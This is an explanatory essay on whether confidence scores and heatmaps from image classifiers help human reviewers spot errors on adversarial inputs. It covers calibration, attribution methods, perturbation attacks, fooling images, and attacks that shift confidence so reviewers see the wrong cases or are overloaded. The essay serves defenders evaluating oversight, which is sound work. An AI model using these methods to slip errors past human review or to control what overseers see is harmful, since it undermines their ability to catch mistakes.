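# Confidence scores and heatmaps as warning signs on adversarial inputs: can human reviewers rely on them?

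## What do a confidence score and a heatmap tell a reviewer?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The label might be a diagnosis for a scan, a type of land cover for a satellite image, or a type of vehicle for an aerial photograph. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, using millions of numerical settings learned from labelled examples. Nobody can check an answer by reading those settings, so where a wrong label could do serious harm, organisations have a person review the classifier's output. Besides the picture and the label, the reviewer often sees a confidence score, which is a number between 0 and 1 attached to the answer, and a heatmap, which is a coloured overlay marking the pixels credited with the answer.

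The confidence score and the heatmap come from the same network that produced the label. This dependence may do little harm on ordinary pictures, but it matters a good deal when somebody has altered the picture to cause a mistake, because the network computes the score and the heatmap, as well as the label, from the altered pixels.

### From raw scores to a confidence score

The last layer of a classifier yields one number for each class on the list, which engineers call a logit. Logits can be of any size, positive or negative, and they have no unit. A function called softmax turns them into numbers that look like probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

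pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the classes are tank, truck and bus, and the logits for a picture are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is "tank" and the confidence score is 0.67, the largest of the three outputs.

Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so 12, 11 and 10 would have given the same outputs. The outputs always add up to 1, so even a photograph of a cow gets scores for tank, truck and bus that total 1. Widening the gaps raises the top score without changing the order of the classes. For example, logits of 6, 3 and 0 still give "tank", but now with a score of 0.95. The formula doesn't guarantee that answers scored 0.95 are right 95 times in 100. This match between score and accuracy is called calibration, and it has to be tested empirically.

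### Calibration, and the data it holds for

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(label is right | score = p) = p

Of 100 answers with a score of 0.8, then, one expects 80 to be right. Scores vary continuously, so no finite test can check the condition at every value of p. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the share of answers in it:

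ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

In an invented example with two bins, the first holds 600 answers with an average score of 0.95, of which 90% are right. The second holds 400 answers with an average score of 0.70, of which 60% are right. The gaps between average score and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

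Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day gave confidence scores that were too high. A 110-layer network sorting small photographs into 100 classes had an ECE of 16.53%. They reduced it to 1.26% with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number T before softmax. They chose T using labelled pictures held out from training. With T = 2, the tank's score in the example above drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The label stays the same because dividing all the logits by one positive number doesn't change their order.

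Temperature scaling assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the pictures used for training, for choosing T and for testing all come from the same distribution. A classifier that is well calibrated on one kind of data can be badly calibrated on another. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in satellite and aerial images. They took 16 pretrained networks, trained a small classifying layer on top of each, and then added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to the test pictures. On clean pictures, the average ECE was about 0.034 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.038 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Under the heaviest cloud, ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across the 16 networks, and average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.15. Almost all of the networks were overconfident. Temperature scaling fitted on clean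 pictures did not help. At medium cloud, the satellite-pretrained group had an average ECE of 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

Other recent work is more encouraging. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current-generation image models stay well calibrated on a set of photographs that differ sharply from the training data, while older models do not. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) also finds better calibration under changed conditions in classifiers built by further training a large pretrained model. These results need not conflict with those of Lehmann and colleagues, who left the pretrained networks frozen and say that retraining the whole network might change the results. A cautious buyer would rely on the ECE in a data sheet only for images like those in the test, and would ask for a new measurement for any others. Even a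 measurement on cloudy images is of limited use against an opponent, because an opponent deliberately tries to produce a wrong label at a high score.

Even when conditions don't change, calibration constrains the score only on average. Lehmann and colleagues point out that a program which returns the overall frequency of each class for every picture is calibrated but uninformative. If 70% of the vehicles in a test set are trucks, a program that answers "truck, 0.7" to everything has an ECE of zero, but a reviewer can't use its score to tell which answers are wrong.

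### Where a heatmap comes from

A heatmap gives each pixel or region a score for its contribution to the model's answer. Several families of methods compute these scores, using different definitions of contribution.

The oldest of the gradient methods uses the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a classifier so simple that its score for a class is a weighted sum of pixel values. In that case the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but close to any given picture a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels:

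Mᵢ = |∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ|

For a colour picture, they take the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. A small change to a bright pixel would therefore move the score a lot. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, but the map only describes how the score responds to small changes in the picture. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that a feature can matter a great deal and still get a gradient near zero if the score has levelled off and small changes no longer move it.

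Integrated gradients are a response to this problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced them in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method begins with a baseline picture x′, often plain black, fades it step by step into the real picture x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The shares then add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output for the picture and the output for the baseline. This exact total is appealing, but the shares depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With the baseline (0, 0), each input gets half the credit, but with (1, 0), the second input gets all of it. Both results are correct answers to different questions. If the baseline for a picture is black, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and can never receive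 any credit, so the black tyres of a truck will stay dark on the map however much the network relies on them.

Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network, the type for which its inventors designed it, builds up a stack of small grids called feature maps, each responding to some visual pattern at some position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last such stack, A¹, A² and so on, and give each map a weight αₖ, the average over all positions of the gradient of the class score with respect to that map. The heatmap is the weighted sum with the negative values set to zero:

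L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want only the evidence in favour of the class, and negative regions probably belong to something else. For the networks they used, the result is a coarse grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the picture, so the smooth colouring a reviewer sees comes from at most 196 separate values. It can show that the vehicle mattered, but it can hardly show whether the turret did. They acknowledge this limit in their own example, where the map highlights the cat but doesn't make clear why the network predicted "tiger cat".

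Perturbation methods leave the inside of the network alone. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered parts of a picture and recorded how the output changed; where covering a part lowers the score, that part gets the credit. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), is a more elaborate version. As *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) sets out the procedure for images, LIME first cuts the picture into patches of neighbouring pixels, called super-pixels. It then makes many copies of the picture with different super-pixels blanked out in a reference colour, and runs them all through the classifier. Finally it fits a weighted sum to the results:

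g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ zᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if super-pixel i is visible and 0 if not, and φᵢ is the credit it receives. The method uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works on a purchased system whose internals are secret. However, it runs the classifier on pictures with flat grey holes, and these pictures may resemble nothing in the training data. The map also changes with how the picture is divided into super-pixels.

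Given these differences, the methods unsurprisingly disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers try to settle such disputes by measuring faithfulness, or how well a heatmap reflects what the model used. A common test blacks out the most highly credited pixels, first 10%, then 20% and so on, and measures how fast the output drops. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, object that most tests of this kind cover only the question "Why husky?", when users often want to know "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". A reviewer of vehicle pictures has the same problem. A map for "tank" that highlights the tracks and the hull may be perfectly faithful, but the hull may be just as good a reason for "armoured personnel carrier".

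Even with a faithful heatmap, the reviewer has to judge whether the highlighted pixels are a good reason for the label, because the colours don't show whether the label is wrong. The software will produce a map for any class the user names, including classes that are plainly absent from the picture.

### Altered inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered on purpose to make a model err. The alteration can take the form of a perturbation, a small change spread over the whole input and often too slight for a person to notice. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, write the usual condition as

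‖x̃ − x‖ < ε

where x is the original picture, x̃ the altered one and ε the budget. There are several ways to measure the distance. Under the most common one the budget limits the largest change to any single pixel value, say to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255; other measures limit the overall size of the change or the number of changed pixels. An adversarial patch works differently. It is a visible, confined pattern, such as a printed sheet on the roof of a vehicle, and inside its borders the attacker may use any colours at all. To add a perturbation someone usually has to get at the image data between the camera and the classifier. For a patch it is enough to get at the scene.

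Attackers with white-box access can see the model's internals and compute the gradient of any output with respect to every pixel, the same quantity that Simonyan and colleagues draw as a heatmap. Attackers with black-box access see only the outputs, but if those include confidence scores, they can estimate the gradient by submitting slightly different pictures and comparing the scores. Hiding the internals therefore slows attackers down but doesn't stop them.

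Attackers usually aim for a wrong label, but not always. A confidence attack raises or lowers the score without changing the label. A joint attack changes the label and also keeps the heatmap plausible.

### How review uses the two cues

In many systems the score determines whether a person sees the case at all. The operator sets a threshold, say 0.9, and the system accepts answers above it automatically and sends the rest to a human. Guo and colleagues, for example, write that a diagnostic network should pass control to doctors when its confidence is low. With a threshold of 0.9, a reviewer would see the tank scored at 0.67 but not the one scored at 0.95, even though the classes are ranked the same in both. A higher threshold catches more errors but takes more labour, and the operator can use past data to choose the balance.

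The reviewer can then catch errors only if they have low scores. An error at 0.97 never reaches the reviewer, however skilled the reviewer is. Lehmann and colleagues tested this with their satellite images, which were corrupted by clouds and noise rather than by an attacker. They set aside the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence, as one would for manual inspection, and measured how much more accurate the remaining 90% were than the whole. As the corruption grew, the gain shrank to nothing, and for a few networks it turned slightly negative, so the score no longer picked out the errors.

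In the other arrangement, a person reviews every case, or every important one, with the score and the heatmap beside the picture. The reviewer checks whether the score is high and whether the colours lie on the object, and weighs both against what is visible in the image. Heatmaps were designed with this use in mind. Selvaraju and colleagues complain that networks fail without warning, and offer their maps to help establish appropriate trust. *Why Should I Trust You?* presents its explanations as a way to decide whether to rely on an individual prediction. This arrangement at least gives a person the chance to catch a confident error, but the score and the heatmap can also do harm, because they may lead the reviewer to dismiss a doubt that the picture alone would have raised.

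### When a cue separates right from wrong

Under either arrangement, the cue has to be diagnostic, meaning that it appears at different rates when the answer is right and when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio measures this difference.

LR = P(cue | answer right) / P(cue | answer wrong)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right once the reviewer has seen the cue equal the odds beforehand times this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the cue is useless even if it looks impressive.

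All the figures in the following example are invented. Suppose that 80% of a classifier's right answers score above 0.9, and that 20% of its ordinary errors do. The ratio for a high score is 80/20 = 4. Now suppose that an attacker causes the errors, and picks alterations that give high scores, so that 99% of them end up above 0.9. The ratio becomes 80/99, or about 0.8. In 1,000 answers of which 900 are right, the counts look like this:

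| | Right answers (900) | If the 100 errors are ordinary | If the 100 errors are adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 720 | 20 | 99 |
| Score of 0.9 or below | 180 | 80 | 1 |

Before looking at the score, a reviewer has odds of 9 to 1 that an answer is right. A high score raises those odds to 36 to 1 when errors are ordinary, but lowers them slightly, to about 7 to 1, when errors are adversarial. A low score is a warning sign for ordinary errors, but under attack it marks an answer that is almost certainly right, with odds of 180 to 1. An operator who sends low-scoring answers to a human would then have people check 181 answers to find a single error, while the other 99 errors go through.

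Real errors will be a mixture of ordinary and adversarial ones. On the same invented figures, the ratio for a high score is still about 2.9 if one error in ten is adversarial, and about 1.3 if half are. It reaches 1, where a high score carries no information, when roughly three quarters are. (A real attack would also add errors, which would lower the odds the reviewer starts from. The table keeps the number of errors at 100 to isolate the change in the cue.) Nobody can determine the mixture from a test set, because it depends on whether an opponent is present and how hard that opponent tries, and it can change overnight.

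The same test applies to heatmaps once the cue is defined, for instance as "the colours lie on the vehicle". If this holds for 90% of right answers and 30% of errors (again invented figures), seeing it triples the odds that the answer is right. But a classifier that mistakes a truck for a tank may well have based its answer on the truck's pixels. The colours then lie on the vehicle whether the answer is right or wrong, and the ratio of the two percentages falls towards 1. An attacker who can shape the heatmap directly may lower the ratio further.

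A reviewer can multiply the ratios from the score and the heatmap only if a high score makes a well-placed heatmap neither more nor less likely, both among right answers and among wrong ones taken separately. Ratios of 4 and 3 would then combine to give 12. One network computes both cues from the same pixels, so this independence would have to be shown by testing.

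## How can a classifier be confident and wrong?

A high confidence score means that one class scored well above the others the classifier can choose from. The formula for the score doesn't measure whether the classifier learned from many similar pictures. A reviewer may still read a high score as a sign that it did, which is often true for ordinary pictures, but an attacker can exploit that assumption.

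### Distance from a boundary

Take a classifier with two classes, tank and truck, that multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w·x + b

The classifier labels a picture "tank" if s is positive and "truck" if s is negative. Here s acts as the gap between two logits, so softmax turns it into a confidence of 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) for "tank". Pictures with s = 0 form the decision boundary, where each class gets 50%. A picture's distance from this boundary is |s| divided by the length of w, so the confidence score of this kind of classifier depends only on that distance.

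Suppose the pictures have 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The length of w is then √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. A picture with s = 2 is at a distance of 2 from the boundary, on the tank side, and has a confidence score of 88%. That score depends only on the picture's position along one direction in a 10,000-dimensional space. Someone could change the picture along the other 9,999 directions until it no longer looked like a vehicle, and the score would still be 88%.

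A distance of 2 is also small for pictures. Two pictures that differ by 0.3 at every pixel are 30 apart, so the boundary may be much closer to the tank than an unrelated photograph is.

In a deep network, the decision boundary is curved, and no fixed factor converts the gap between logits into a distance between pictures. The confidence score still depends only on that gap, which can be large even for an unfamiliar picture.

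### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how a change too faint to notice can carry a picture across the boundary. They start from the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes of that size. A weighted sum responds to them all the same. Adding a perturbation η to the picture moves the score by w·η, and if the budget allows a change of at most ε at each pixel, the largest increase comes from

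η = ε sign(w)

The attack raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε. With n pixels and an average absolute weight of m, the score rises by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

An attacker who wants the tank to pass for a truck lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. With 10,000 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.05 per pixel, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5, from 2 to −3. The classifier goes from 88% confidence in "tank" to 95% confidence in "truck".

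Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.05 with equal probability, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.05, a hundredth of the change the attacker causes. Good performance on noisy images is therefore weak evidence that a classifier resists attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same trick to work on them. The training loss measures how wrong the network's answer is, and they used its gradient with respect to the pixels in place of the weights. This "fast gradient sign method" takes one backward pass through the network. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a deep maxout network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A shallow classifier misread 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. On CIFAR-10,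 a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels.

The digit experiments used a large budget, 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that a digit's pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and that people can still read the altered digits. When they trained a network on adversarial inputs, its error rate under attack fell to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the remaining errors was 81.4%.

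Researchers dispute whether linearity is the true cause. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's basic assumption, that a network acts as a single linear function near a picture. Many networks are made of many linear pieces joined together, and the paper found that the line from a picture to its altered version crossed many of them. Attack directions tended to cross more pieces than random directions did.

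That result counts against the assumption as stated, but small pushes can still add up if neighbouring pieces slope in similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues had plotted the logits for one digit as they strengthened the perturbation, and found long, nearly straight stretches where the wrong label held steady. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) still treats the cause as an open problem. It mentions two other explanations, that altered pictures fall in regions where training data are scarce and that networks learn features which predict the label well on ordinary data but are easy to disturb. Under either explanation, a reviewer has no reason to expect a low score on an altered picture.

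### Confident labels for meaningless images

If the score doesn't measure familiarity, some images that resemble nothing should still score near 100%. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for such images with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the result through the classifier. If the new image scores higher than the current best for any class, it becomes the new best for that class. The search needs only the confidence scores, so black-box access is enough.

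For every digit, the program needed fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that a digit classifier labelled as that digit with a score of at least 99.99%. AlexNet, a well-known network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, was harder to fool with static. When the program altered pixels independently, the median score after 20,000 generations was only 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. When it used an encoding that produces regular patterns with symmetry and repetition, the median score after 5,000 generations was 88.11%, about the same as for real photographs.

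The patterns show what the network was responding to. The "starfish" image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Many images repeat one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the score a little. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the search only had to find features that set a class apart from the others, and that an image can have those features without the object's overall shape. They also retrained the digit classifier with the fooling images in a class of their own. It learned to recognise them, but the search still found new ones, even after many rounds of retraining.

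A classifier can be confident and wrong even on random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 pictures of noise to a digit classifier and counted any score above 0.5 as an error. The error rate was 98.35%, at an average confidence of 92.8%. They ran the same test on a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives a class a high score only near a stored central example, and it made no errors. The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. So a classifier's confidence can drop on unfamiliar input. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep ones, they couldn't get them to fit even the training data well.

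### Far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this overconfidence follows from the design of networks whose units apply the ReLU function or a close variant. ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

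The theorem has one further premise, that in no region do two classes have identical weights. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The conclusion is that for almost every input x there is a class k with

exp(fₖ(αx)) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ(αx)) → 1 as α → ∞

where f stands for the logits and α is a number that multiplies every input value. Going far enough in almost any direction thus brings the confidence as close to 100% as one likes.

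There are finitely many regions and none has dents, so a straight line outwards from the origin must eventually enter one and stay there. Every logit then changes at a constant rate as α grows. The class with the highest rate widens its lead over each of the others without limit, and softmax brings its score ever closer to 1. If one class leads a single rival by 0.5α, its score is 73% at α = 2 and 99.3% at α = 10. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because it only divides the lead by a constant, and a larger α makes up for that.

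It is less clear how much this matters for images, because pixel values can't grow without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, so they scaled up pictures of random noise until the score reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled pictures were not valid images because they had pixel values outside the permitted range. But when the researchers forced the values back into that range, nearly all the pictures (98.7% to 99.9%, depending on the network) still scored above 95%.

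The theorem also doesn't address small perturbations, which by definition keep the image close to the original. It covers only networks made of linear pieces. Vision transformers, a newer type of image model, use an operation called attention that isn't piecewise linear, so the theorem leaves open whether they have the same problem.

Later designers tried to make the score reflect distance from the training data. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) tested several such methods with white-box access in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained classifiers on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which include aeroplanes and dogs, and then showed them photographs of digits. The classifiers should have given these photographs low scores, and the system was set to reject anything below 0.9. A method called SNGP rejected 90% of the clean digits but only 2% after a perturbation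 of at most 0.016 per pixel, about 4 steps on a 0 to 255 scale. The rejection rate for DUQ, which uses radial basis functions, fell from 100% to 72%, and to 4% when the perturbation limit was four times as large. A third method, DUE, still rejected about 80% of the digits at every limit tested, but its rejection rate fell from 69% to 1% in a second experiment, with classifiers trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters. These methods improve the score on unfamiliar pictures that are unaltered.

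### Confident errors with no attacker

Some unaltered photographs have the same effect on a classifier as an attack. For the ImageNet-A set in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded pictures of 200 familiar kinds of object. They removed every picture that a standard network, ResNet-50, classified correctly or for which it gave the true class a probability above 15%, then chose clear pictures from the rest by hand. A different network, DenseNet-121, classified about 2% of the remaining 7,500 images correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually get 90% or more on normal pictures of the same classes, and the researchers estimate that people get about 90% on ImageNet-A itself.

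Many errors come from an object's surroundings. Classifiers associated snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. In different frames of a swimming alligator, the label changed between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes natural adversarial images as ones that algorithms confidently misclassify but people don't. The selection for ImageNet-A doesn't guarantee this, because an image with a low score for its true class may not have a high score for any wrong class. The second set, ImageNet-O, fits the description better. It holds 2,000 pictures of things that belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept only those that ResNet-50 labeled confidently. They tested whether the confidence scores of various networks could be used to separate these pictures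 from ordinary ones, on a measure where guessing gets about 16.7% and perfect separation gets 100%. DenseNet-121 got 16.1%, and the best network they tried got 24.8%.

Neither set shows how common such errors are, because the researchers searched for them. For the dragonfly pictures, they downloaded 81,413 images, of which 8,925 (11%) passed the filter. They selected 80 of these by hand, though they say hundreds more would have qualified. Reviewers can't take a confident error on a clear picture as proof of an attack.

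These figures also become outdated as models improve. On ImageNet-A, the best network in the study, a vision transformer, got 28.2% right, compared with about 2% for older designs. The networks in all these experiments date from 2022 or earlier, so a buyer in 2026 can't use their error rates to judge how often a current vision model, or a vision-language model that answers in text, is confidently wrong under attack. The buyer would need to test the product itself and record how many successful attacks score above the operator's threshold.

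### Attacks that stop at the boundary

A confidence threshold catches some attacks. An attacker who looks for the smallest change that alters the label will stop just past the boundary, where the score is barely above 50% in a two-class model. In the tank example, a change of 0.02 per pixel brings s down to 0, and anything slightly larger gives "truck" at a little over 50%. Any sensible threshold would send that picture to a human. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* that attacks that stop when the wrong class reaches about 50% are often easy to spot, because clean pictures tend to score higher.

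But the attacker can keep altering the image after the label flips. To get "truck" past a threshold of 0.9, s has to fall to about −2.2, which takes a change of 0.042 per pixel. That is roughly twice the change needed to flip the label, but still small. A threshold of 0.99 requires a change of 0.066. The threshold therefore forces the attacker to alter the image more, and its value depends on whether the larger alteration is visible or impossible to make.

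Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how much harder it is to attack a CIFAR-10 classifier when the altered pictures must have softmax outputs about as far from an even spread over the classes as those of clean pictures. Without this requirement, every attempt succeeded, and the average change, measured as a straight-line distance, was 0.43. With it, between 63% and 83% of attempts succeeded, depending on how closely the outputs had to match, and the average change was between 1.08 and 2.82. The largest change to any single pixel grew much less, from 0.081 to between 0.101 and 0.153. This is a real gain for the defender, but Hendrycks and Gimpel accept that attackers can already bypass a detector based on softmax outputs.

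Hein and colleagues attacked four normally trained networks, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 for handwritten digits and 0.1 for the other pictures. Even 0.1 is a generous limit, about 25 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. They then set the confidence threshold so that 95% of clean pictures would pass.

| Pictures | Average confidence, clean | Average confidence, attacked | Attacked pictures that pass the threshold |
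|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.991 | 0.999 | 99.2% |
| Photographed digits (SVHN) | 0.980 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.949 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.751 | 0.999 | 100% |

The attacked pictures scored higher on average than the clean ones. In the 100-class case, a clean picture outscored an attacked one in only about 1% of comparisons. Flagging extremely high scores instead of low ones would work quite well against this attack, at least where clean pictures seldom score so high. It would fail against an attacker who stops earlier and aims for an ordinary-looking score, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did in their experiment.

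## Can an attacker control the confidence score itself?

The attackers in the experiments so far wanted a wrong label, and a high score came with it. An attacker can also change only the score and leave the label alone. This doesn't affect the model's accuracy, but if reviewers use a score threshold to choose which answers to check, the attacker can control which ones they see.

### Moving the score and keeping the label

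Suppose a classifier gives picture x the label k, and call the softmax output for that label pₖ(x). A confidence attack looks for a perturbation δ that makes this output as high or as low as possible, stays within the budget ε, and leaves k on top:

max or min pₖ(x + δ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and pₖ(x + δ) ≥ pⱼ(x + δ) for every other class j

An attacker needs only a small change to control the score of the linear tank classifier from the previous section. Its tank picture had s = 2, which gives a score of 88%, and a change of 0.02 per pixel brought it to the boundary. A change of 0.01 per pixel moves s by 1 in either direction, so an attacker could put the score anywhere between 73% and 95% while keeping the label "tank". Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, call such a range the uncertainty span. They argue that every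 published attack of this kind amounts to picking a point within it, and they find that training on adversarial inputs makes it narrower.

A wrong label costs the attacker more. With a change of 0.04 per pixel, someone who wants a confident "truck" has to take s from 2 down through 0, where the score is 50%, and ends at −2, with a score of 88%. Someone who is content with "tank" can spend the same change in the other direction and reach s = 6, or 99.8%. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, saw the same pattern in deep networks. When an attack had to cause an error, the network's estimated uncertainty first rose as the picture crossed the boundary, and fell only afterwards. Attacks that ignored correctness lowered it from the start and were more effective overall. (Their attacker doesn't care about the label, which is slightly different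 from having to preserve it, but accuracy on familiar pictures didn't fall.)

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, also point out that an operator who monitors accuracy will see no change during the attack. Even a partly successful attack does some damage, they note, as soon as one wrong answer gets a higher confidence score than one right answer.

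### What happens to the review queue

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues describe two attacks on the human operator or program that uses a classifier's output. The first, which is the only one they built and tested, lowers the uncertainty so that people accept answers they should have checked. For example, police monitoring a crowd might trust a count that bad lighting has made too low. The second raises the uncertainty so that people distrust everything, and a doctor might spend extra time on tumour images that didn't need it. In security terms, the first attack harms the system's integrity and the second its availability.

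The table from the first section, with 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and a threshold of 0.9, can illustrate both. All the figures are invented. Without an attack, the queue holds 260 cases (180 right answers and 80 errors), and the other 20 errors pass without review. One reviewer has 390 minutes for the queue, or 90 seconds per case. Suppose the reviewer spots 90% of errors at that pace, 95% with about two minutes per case, and 50% with half a minute.

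| | Cases in queue | Errors in queue | Time per case | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 260 | 80 | 90 s | 72 | 28 |
| Scores raised on 60 errors | 200 | 20 | 117 s | 19 | 81 |
| Scores lowered on 520 right answers | 780 | 80 | 30 s | 40 | 60 |
| Scores raised on 60 errors and lowered on 60 right answers | 260 | 20 | 90 s | 18 | 82 |

The classifier is right 90% of the time in every row. In the second row, the reviewer has a shorter queue and works more carefully than usual, yet nearly three times as many errors go through. In the third row, the reviewer could spend 90 seconds on each case, but would then finish only 260 of the 780 cases. If the cases were reviewed in random order, those 260 would include about 27 of the 80 errors.

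An operator would notice if the queue tripled, and might respond by lowering the threshold, which would let more errors through. The attack in the last row is harder to notice because accuracy and queue length are the same as on a normal day. It also takes only 120 altered pictures, compared with 520 for the flood. But the error rate among the 740 answers that nobody checks rises from under 3% to about 11%, and the operator would discover this only by having someone check a random sample of those answers.

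The same harm can come from inside the system. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that uncertainty signals can hide errors or deny people a service while accuracy stays high, and discusses how someone can induce artificial uncertainty so that the model declines to answer. So a reviewer whose queue fills with easy cases can't assume that an outsider altered the pictures.

### How far the scores move

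Obadinma and colleagues measured how much an attacker can change the confidence scores of deep networks. They attacked two image classifiers, the convolutional ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), on images from CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and a set of German traffic signs. They used four attacks. The first lowers every score, and the second raises every score. The third, called the maximum miscalibration attack, lowers the scores of right answers and raises those of wrong ones. The fourth gives each answer a random target score. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after the first three attacks, all with black-box access. Accuracy didn't change.

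| Classifier and pictures | Accuracy | ECE before | All scores lowered | All scores raised | Right answers lowered, errors raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 |
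| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.961 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 |
| ViT, traffic signs | 0.947 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 |

Random target scores produced an ECE between 0.344 and 0.558. These scores look more natural than a large number of very high or very low ones, but they carry almost no information.

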